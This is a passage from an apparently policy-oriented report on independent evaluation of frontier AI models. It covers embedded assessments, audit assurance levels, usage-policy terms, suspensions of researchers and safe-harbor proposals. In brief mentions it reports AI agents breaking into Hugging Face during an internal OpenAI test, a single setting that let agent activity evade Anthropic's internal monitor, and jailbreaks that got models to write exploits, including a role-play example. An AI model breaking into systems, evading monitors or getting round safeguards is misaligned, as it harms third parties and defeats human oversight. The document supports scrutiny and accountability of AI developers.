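Those break-ins happened inside a testing program, and no API customer could have discovered them. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed the gap only while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities and behavior, and before METR had reviewed them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

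Some of the models in these logs never go on sale. On July 15, 2026, the cutoff date for Anthropic's report, the company was using an internal "Model 2", which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access that customers could not buy, both to their most capable internal models at the time and to those models' raw reasoning.

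The models companies use internally may also run under different conditions from the ones they sell. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that internal models often run without the usual safeguards and that published tests may not reflect how companies use them (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off during an internal test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A victim can therefore reveal an internal incident that neither the developer nor any customer has reported, but only after the harm has occurred.

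### What METR saw in the withheld evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much internal evidence can change an outsider's view. In the report, Anthropic argued that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the company's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own.

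Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the report's evidence was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have viewed the monitoring more favorably, and more API access would not have corrected that view.

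A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research itself, and this time METR had extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Even perfect testing of a company's products could not show whether its research has sped up, because that is a question about its staff and projects.

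### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls such arrangements embedded assessments and compares them to on-site inspections of banks and nuclear plants.

Two early trials gave evaluators access beyond the public API. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Even on site, they could not query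 the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and the records were so extensive that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced a longer arrangement, under which six METR employees got access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participating organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models undermine attempts to align or control them,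 during training and in internal use.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo could say this publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. If it hadn't, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as reassuring.

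### What deeper access costs in independence

An embedded evaluator needs the company's invitation and must negotiate with the company over what they may see. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to redact any passage or veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over the six METR employees' reports and can require only narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

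Redaction can still keep most of the evidence from readers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, whereas anyone with an account can check a published prompt and its answer.

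The choice of evaluators is harder to assess from outside. As with research credits, a company can leave out its harshest critics, and an evaluator may hope to be asked back. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers agree on access and publication rights in advance and that evaluators keep editorial control. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. If developers used them, the published assessments would tend to be the favorable ones, much as the best scores survived when developers could test many variants on Chatbot Arena.

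An evaluator who buys public access as a customer avoids most of these problems, because the developer can't choose who buys access or edit the report. Evidence from customers and evidence from embedded evaluators are therefore most useful together. If embedded evaluators reported that a safeguard worked and a customer got past it the next day, the developer would have to explain the difference.

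### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. Unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, they take into account how far the auditor has to trust the company and how much of the company the audit covers. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit could find | What it could still miss | Cost |
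|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of API access to several model versions, with reasoning text and classifiers that can be turned off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need expert prompting; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, staff interviews, samples of training logs | Careless practices; selectively reported test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
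| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access and continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records by several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

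Testing through a public account falls below both AL1 and AAL-1. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders invested soon. Several of them work for organizations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but their cost estimates do not present the higher levels as easy to reach.

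By length alone, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would fit AAL-1, and Apollo's four months would fit AAL-2. But AAL-2 also requires auditors to look at company practices well beyond one project, and Apollo's complaint suggests its access may fall short of that. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, although outsiders can't confirm what METR's staff can see.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing a company's most visible model and assuming that its other models are equally safe. Evaluators who rely on public API access are especially prone to this mistake. The cheapest AAL-1 audit costs $300,000, which would also buy about 8.3 million short answers from a top model. If none of those answers showed a failure, an evaluator could put the product's failure rate on such questions below about one in 2.8 million, but would still know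 nothing about the company's other models.

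## Usage policies, account suspensions and legal risk

An evaluator can buy public access without negotiating with the developer, but must accept its contract. Jailbreaking a model or measuring its hidden width can break that contract. The usual penalty is losing the account, though the developer could in principle sue.

### How a usage policy becomes binding

A usage policy gets its legal force from the terms of service. Under the agreement OpenAI issued in May 2025 for API and business customers, a customer accepts the terms by clicking "I agree" or by using the service. The agreement incorporates the usage policies, so anyone who breaks a policy also breaks the contract. OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version, with 30 days' notice if it decides the change materially affects customers. Continued use counts as acceptance, so an evaluator running a six-month study has to keep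 checking the terms for changes.

OpenAI may suspend a customer who breaks the agreement or the policies. It may also suspend a customer if the law requires it, or to stop a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. It promises to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but it can act without notice where necessary. In the version for government customers that the US General Services Administration approved in April 2026, OpenAI gave up the right to suspend a customer merely for breaking the agreement.

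### Which tests OpenAI's terms forbid

These restrictions do not affect most capability testing. A customer may send 10,000 math questions by script, and the agreement does not ban publishing the score. The table shows which tests are affected.

| OpenAI's restriction | Tests it affects | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No bypassing of "protective measures or safety mitigations" | Jailbreaks, even if the evaluator reports them to OpenAI | None in the clause |
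| No reverse engineering, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" | Recovering a model's last layer or hidden width | Where the law overrides the ban |
| No getting around rate or usage limits | Splitting a large test among several accounts to finish sooner | None in the clause |
| No extracting data except as the service permits | Scraping a chat interface | Ordinary API requests |
| No using outputs to develop competing models | Training a rival model on the answers, for instance to study distillation | Classifiers that the customer doesn't distribute or sell; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service |
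| No breaking of the usage policies | Asking for help with a forbidden activity, perhaps even to count refusals | Some uses that OpenAI has approved |

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they extracted the last layer of two of its models. Without that permission, they would have broken OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering. The clause on bypassing safeguards applies regardless of motive, so a researcher who sends a jailbreak breaches it just as a criminal would.

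The agreement with OpenAI bars either party from putting the other's name on its website or in media without written permission. If OpenAI applied this clause literally, it would cover any benchmark report that names OpenAI and could hinder publication. The clause is probably aimed at companies that advertise a partnership, because it also bans public statements about the relationship. OpenAI has a separate policy on sharing and publication, but the agreement prevails if the two conflict.

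These clauses come from the May 2025 text. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version dated January 1, 2026, and had recorded no changes to it as of October 21. The April 2026 government version repeats the restrictions word for word, so the current public version probably contains them too.

### Five providers compared

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms five providers had in force in November 2025. They sorted the clauses into 15 categories, such as weapons, privacy and misinformation. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Google had only a few specific clauses in each category, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean strict rules.

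All five providers prohibit abuse of the platform, which often includes breaching guardrails and getting around a ban. Davidson and colleagues conclude that research on breaching guardrails is prohibited, even if the researcher calls it red-teaming. This conclusion seems right for someone with an ordinary account, but it is too broad for evaluators authorized by a developer, for example through a program for vetted customers.

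Rules about subject matter can also restrict research. OpenAI requires its approval for national security or intelligence uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. A university team with military funding might therefore need approval without knowing how to request it. Anthropic bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Google's rules are spread over its Gemini API terms, its general API terms and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, so a customer may struggle to tell which apply.

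Anthropic and xAI also define competition more broadly than OpenAI does, because their business terms cover competing products and services as well as models. A company that tests Claude to improve its own chatbot could breach Anthropic's terms, even if it doesn't train any model on Claude's answers. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI companies may struggle to do such benchmarking within the terms.

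The comparison covers providers' written policies, which can differ a lot from how they enforce them. xAI's terms prohibited content that endangers children, and the company had said it would suspend offenders. Yet Davidson and colleagues report that in January 2026 people were still using its Grok model to make sexualized images of children.

### What is known about suspensions

The main evidence on suspended researchers comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), in which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. They knew of four of these companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney), with Midjourney doing so most often. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the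 researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost their accounts, what they had asked the models, or whether they regained access. The group drew on its own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, and acknowledged that this left out anyone who was too worried to start. It also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The survey is good evidence that suspensions happened, but not of how common they were.

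The paper describes only one case in detail, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. It did not refund the fees for suspended accounts, which can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account is difficult because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

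Midjourney also added penalties to its terms, warning customers who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Longpre and colleagues interpret the change as an attempt to deter research into copyright. Their account gives only Southen's side of the dispute, and it concerns a consumer subscription because Midjourney had no public API.

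In the clearest recent case, one company suspended an account after GAO's covert tests of chat services. The company had good reason to suspect misuse, so the case is weak evidence of how companies treat researchers. The suspension came too late to affect the tests, but a suspension on the first day could have ended them. There seem to be few other public reports of researchers losing accounts in 2025 and 2026. Suspensions may be rare, or researchers may keep quiet in the hope of getting their accounts back.

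Fear of suspension may matter more than the number of suspensions, because an evaluator who loses an account also loses access for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder attacks to stay out of trouble, or study open-weight models, which they can run without an account. If so, too few findings will be published about how the most popular closed models respond to the most dangerous requests.

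### Lawsuits and prosecution

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim a developer could bring. Gorijavolu and colleagues note that breaking a platform's terms is generally a civil matter, and that the platform may respond by closing the account, blocking the IP address, sending a cease-and-desist letter or suing.

OpenAI's agreement sends most disputes to a single private arbitrator, although the company can still ask a court to stop abuse of the service. It limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This cap doesn't apply to "willful misconduct", and OpenAI could argue that writing a jailbreak qualifies because it is deliberate. The customer must also cover third-party claims that arise from forbidden use, again without a cap. For example, a website's owner might bring such a claim if an agent under test damaged the site.

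Two US statutes could add legal risk. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access can be sued and, in many cases, prosecuted. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could use the act against researchers who query a model in unintended ways, though they admit that applying it to attacks on AI models is complicated.

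The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, and the court held that misusing information one is entitled to access does not violate the act. By that reasoning, an evaluator who sends forbidden prompts from a paid account looks fairly safe under the act. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban has a weaker defense, because the company has withdrawn its permission.

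Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. To use it against a jailbreak, a developer would have to argue that the model's safeguards are such a measure. That argument seems weak when the jailbreak yields only an answer and no copy of the model, but researchers were uncertain enough to seek an exemption. Violations can be criminal if they are willful and for commercial advantage or private gain.

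So far, legal action over AI testing has mostly been threatened rather than taken. Companies have used the computer-crime law against security researchers in other fields, but there seems to be no public case of a leading AI developer suing someone over a good-faith safety test, though private arbitration would leave few traces. The best-known accusation came from OpenAI, which asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times*' copyright suit partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper for hacking.

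In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. An evaluator looking for a way around a cybersecurity filter could reasonably claim to qualify, but one testing for racial bias or bad medical advice may not be able to, because neither is obviously a security flaw. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department could change it without a vote in Congress. Good faith also doesn't necessarily excuse the content an evaluator generates, because in some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even for red-teaming.

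### Who may open an account

Access that is open to any customer also has conditions. OpenAI requires accurate account information, so an evaluator who signs up under an invented name breaks the contract. Using a real name that the company is unlikely to recognize would be safer, though less anonymous.

OpenAI serves only customers in the countries and territories it lists as supported. It bars customers who are in countries under a US embargo or on US lists of restricted parties. It also bars prompts containing information that requires a government license to export, which could rule out some realistic tests of weapons knowledge. Researchers in unsupported countries might turn to resellers, but OpenAI's agreement forbids trading in API keys, and nearly half of the reseller endpoints that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested failed a check of the model's identity.

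### The 19 days without Claude Fable 5

Even a customer who satisfies all these conditions can lose access suddenly. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept selling its other models.

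The order followed a safety test in which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

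If Anthropic is right, the researchers showed that the safeguards could fail, but not that the failure gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that reading. The administration said it was worried that hostile actors could jailbreak the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

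On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on July 1, with access through the cloud companies to follow.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. This probably explains why Mercor measured lower software-engineering scores after the relaunch.

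The order may also make anonymous testing harder. In its client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of AI users. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers, but every evaluator would have to prove their identity.

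### Why developers keep the terms strict

Developers' best argument for strict terms is that they can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, which is also why Anthropic made its filters so broad. An exception for self-declared researchers would be useless, because attackers would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is difficult, but believe outside reviewers could do it.

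Closing accounts is also part of the defense. Anthropic doesn't expect any safeguard to resist every jailbreak, so it relies on monitoring to detect successful attacks and shut them down. If the provider closes the account after 100 attempts, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success on each has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 95% after 3,000 attempts.

Closing accounts that early also severely limits what an evaluation can establish. An evaluator with only 100 answers and no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is below 3%, so a provider that suspends accounts quickly will look less thoroughly tested.

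The safety argument doesn't justify every restriction, though. Southen's pictures couldn't help anyone carry out an attack, and the main risk they posed to Midjourney was a copyright suit. Longpre and colleagues suspect that some companies also restrict research to avoid bad publicity and litigation. The safety argument is much stronger in cybersecurity and biology, where a successful test produces something an attacker could use.

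## The 2024 safe harbor proposal and what followed

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models from lawsuits and account suspensions. Hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates signed it. ARVA, whose member Borhane Blili-Hamelin helped write the letter, summarizes it as arguing that the public needs independent evaluation of high-impact AI systems, that company policies can discourage it, and that companies should offer evaluators basic protections and fairer access.

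The accompanying paper, which has 23 authors, contains wording that a company could adopt. It proposes that companies voluntarily promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend or restrict their accounts (a technical safe harbor). Both promises would cover research into any flaw, including attempts to get answers that the usage policy forbids. Some companies already had safe harbors, but these were much narrower and mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a way into other people's accounts.

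### The legal safe harbor

In the draft by Longpre and colleagues, the company promises not to bring or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy (its rules for finding and reporting flaws). Including threats makes sense because a lawyer's letter can stop a graduate student's research even if no case reaches court.

Under the other clauses, the company would agree not to bring a Digital Millennium Copyright Act claim against the researcher for circumventing its technical protections. It would also treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, which would remove the basis for a claim of unauthorized access.

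The company would also waive any terms of service and usage policies that prohibit the research, but only for that research. A researcher allowed to jailbreak a chatbot under this clause still could not use the same account to train a competing model.

Under the last clause, if a third party sues the researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith. It would not have to pay for the researcher's defense.

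### The technical safe harbor

A company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account. The technical safe harbor would therefore commit the company to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. In their launch post, Longpre and colleagues also count rate limiting as a possible penalty.

The company could not restrict research just because the results might be against its interests. This clause would have mattered to Reid Southen, whose work on Midjourney exposed Midjourney to copyright claims. The company would also run an access program with independent, transparent and timely review of research proposals. It would offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricted for alleged misuse, and reinstate accounts it had penalized for good-faith research.

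This promise is weaker than the legal one. A company that suspends a researcher by mistake may still have made all reasonable efforts, and the draft provides no compensation for lost time. It also does not require the company to turn off its safeguard classifiers, so a protected researcher could still get only refusals.

### What the researcher promises in return

The researcher may investigate any behavior, but only in AI systems the company has declared in scope. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law.

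Researchers must not violate privacy, disrupt systems, destroy data or make the service worse for other users. For example, an evaluator could attack a chatbot in their own conversation but could not plant instructions on a public web page for other people's chatbots to follow. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, the researcher must stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete every copy of the data.

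### A forbidden answer, reported and published

Suppose a researcher tells a chatbot to play a character in a novel and gets it to write a working exploit, which the usage policy forbids. The researcher runs the exploit only on their own computer, reports the prompt to the developer, and publishes it 90 days later.

Under terms like OpenAI's, the researcher has broken the contract by getting around a safeguard, even if they reported it promptly. A developer that offered a legal safe harbor would have waived that term and given up its claims under the two statutes. It also could not have blocked publication on May 31 just because it had not fixed the flaw. But if the researcher had published on March 10 without the developer's agreement, they would have broken the disclosure rules and lost the protection.

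Suppose the developer also suspends the account on March 1, when its monitoring detects the exploit. Under the technical safe harbor, the researcher could appeal and get the account back if the reviewer accepts that the research was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest 30 days as a fair time limit for an appeal. That is about half the notice Anthropic gave before it retired Claude Sonnet 4, so a researcher could win the appeal and still have too little time to finish the study.

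Both promises bind only the developer. The company whose software the exploit attacks could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. The developer's authorization would make it hard to prove unauthorized access to the chatbot, but running the exploit on a stranger's server would be a separate offense. Producing a sexual image of a child with the chatbot could also be a crime in itself, and no company can authorize it.

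Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance on red-teaming that produces illegal content and, where appropriate, to create safe harbors of their own. They think guaranteed protection from prosecution may require a statute, but a policy statement like the US Justice Department's on security research would be a start.

### Why the company should not be the only judge

In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research, but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that such wording be removed.

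A researcher can follow every rule and still not know whether the promise applies until the company has seen the results. The company has the most reason to question a researcher's good faith when the results are embarrassing. A promise that the company can cancel at that point gives researchers little reason to take the risk.

Longpre and colleagues want protection to depend on conduct that a researcher could later prove in court, such as what the researcher tested, when they reported it and how long they waited before publishing. This idea comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's proposal for social media research, which focuses on the conditions of access rather than on who gets it.

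This works well for lawsuits, which a judge or arbitrator would have to decide anyway, but less well for suspensions. A provider may have to decide within minutes whether to close an account, and a court could take months to review that decision. For suspensions, Longpre and colleagues therefore propose other ways to tell researchers from attackers.

### Review before the research starts

One option is for trusted outside organizations, such as universities, government bodies or nonprofits, to approve researchers in advance. Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which companies already donate computing credits. Each organization would get its own API keys, decide which researchers could use them, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers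 studying Meta's social media data.

If outsiders approved researchers in advance, a developer could not choose its own critics unless it also chose the outsiders. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company might accept only a few partners or exclude the more critical ones. Universities might also hesitate to take responsibility for what hundreds of researchers do with their API keys.

### Appeal after a suspension

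The other option is an appeal after the company has acted. In the version Longpre and colleagues sketch, researchers still register beforehand, giving their names, API key, institution, research topic and timetable, and listing the sensitive subjects they expect to raise.

If the company's monitoring flags an account, the company checks whether the account is registered and may suspend it if it isn't. For a registered account, the company checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the forbidden prompts match the stated topic and timetable, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

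Requiring an institutional affiliation would exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to protect. Southen, an independent artist, would probably fail this check. The legal safe harbor is fairer in this respect because it covers anyone who follows the rules.

Registration also conflicts with anonymous testing, because it tells the provider which accounts belong to evaluators. Having a university do the review would reduce this problem if many projects shared the university's keys, but the provider would still know the requests came from researchers. An evaluator could look for jailbreaks with a registered account and use an anonymous one to check that other customers get the same answers, but the technical safe harbor would protect only the registered account.

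### Objections to the proposal

Critics may worry that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the safe harbor covers only people who obey the law and report what they find, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret gets no protection. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor but a less complete one for the technical safe harbor, because an attacker whose account stays open long enough to produce a working exploit doesn't need to win an appeal.

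The size of this risk depends on how well registration screens people. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to registered researchers and 980 to attackers. If registration keeps out 99% of the attackers, about 10 get through, and about a third of the accounts that seem to qualify for an exemption would belong to attackers. Longpre and colleagues expect their process to stop the vast majority of malicious users, but they call for more empirical work on these trade-offs and admit that others may weigh them differently.

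The same example suggests that review need not take much work. The company can suspend the 970 unregistered accounts as it does now and look closely at only the other 30. Advance approval takes more work because someone has to read every application, including those from researchers whose accounts would never have been flagged. Longpre and colleagues mention that some access programs already had backlogs, and they propose sharing the work with universities and nonprofits.

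A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if they came close to certain danger thresholds. Promises to researchers are easier to keep, but a company might regret them after a damaging report. Withdrawing a promise presumably would not expose researchers to legal action for work done while it was in force, though few would want to test this in court. A law would be more dependable. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the proposal, made their case to US policymakers in June 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

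A safe harbor would let more people run the tests that the public API supports, especially jailbreaks. Even a perfect one would not give evaluators a model's weights, token probabilities or full reasoning text. Longpre and colleagues describe the technical safe harbor as a precondition for deeper access, and they report that researchers also want access to models' internal values, versions without safety training, and models that don't change during a study.

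### OpenAI's change and the first year

In late January 2024, before the letter came out, OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues rated this policy the closest to a full legal safe harbor among those of the seven companies they surveyed, but found it unclear which activities it covered. The word "academic" might exclude journalists and independent testers, for example. OpenAI did not reply when they emailed to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy.

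Cohere also allowed deliberate attacks on its API if researchers reported harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the results. It did not explicitly promise not to sue.

The other companies seem to have been slower to respond. In February 2025, eleven months after the letter, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. They supported the proposal and set a high standard for "comprehensive", but they had given OpenAI credit for its change when it happened.

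### The petition for a copyright exemption

Another attempt to protect researchers went through the US Copyright Office. Every three years, the office considers exemptions from the anti-circumvention rule in Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Security researchers had already won an exemption this way. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would cover research into bias in generative AI.

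The Copyright Office took three rounds of public comments on the new proposals. On October 25, 2024, it rejected the proposed AI exemption, which by then covered "trustworthiness" research more generally, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) quotes the office's view that Section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies."

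The rejection left researchers' legal position unchanged and did not make AI research illegal. The law in question may not apply to jailbreaks at all. Even with an exemption, a company could have closed researchers' accounts for breaking its terms, which is the problem they meet most often.

Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026, and any exemptions granted will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. On October 28, the office said it intended to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions. The AI proposal never became an exemption, so it can't be renewed. Its supporters would have had to file a new petition, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

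### Coordinated flaw reporting

A researcher with a safe harbor still needs somewhere to send a report. In March 2025, a group that included some of the same researchers proposed a common reporting system in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper describes a standard report form, modeled on those used in software security, that makes it easier for a company to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The system fills in some fields automatically, and others are optional.

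The group asked companies to accept reports from anyone, not just from evaluators under contract. It also repeated the call for a safe harbor, this time emphasizing that researchers should be protected unless there was evidence that they had broken the company's rules of engagement. Under a sole-discretion clause, a company can deny protection without any evidence.

The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* compares it to a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. It would be useful because a jailbreak written for one model often works on others. At present, a researcher who finds such a jailbreak has to work out which companies to warn and contact each separately. Some of those companies may not offer a safe harbor, even if the company whose model the researcher first tested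 does.

### The European code's rule against retaliation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what the 2024 letter asked for. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. That access includes the models' reasoning text and, generally, versions with the fewest safeguards.

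The companies also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases. That is about six weeks, roughly half the usual 90 days.

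The promise combines a legal and a technical safe harbor, but it appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its published criteria. Someone who opens an account and starts testing does not clearly qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding obligations under the EU's AI Act.

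### HackerOne's standard wording

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, published a ready-made safe harbor for AI research. An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if third parties sue them over authorized work (HackerOne, 2026). These promises closely match the legal safe harbor proposed in 2024. The announcement does not mention account suspensions, so the technical half of the 2024 proposal is largely missing.

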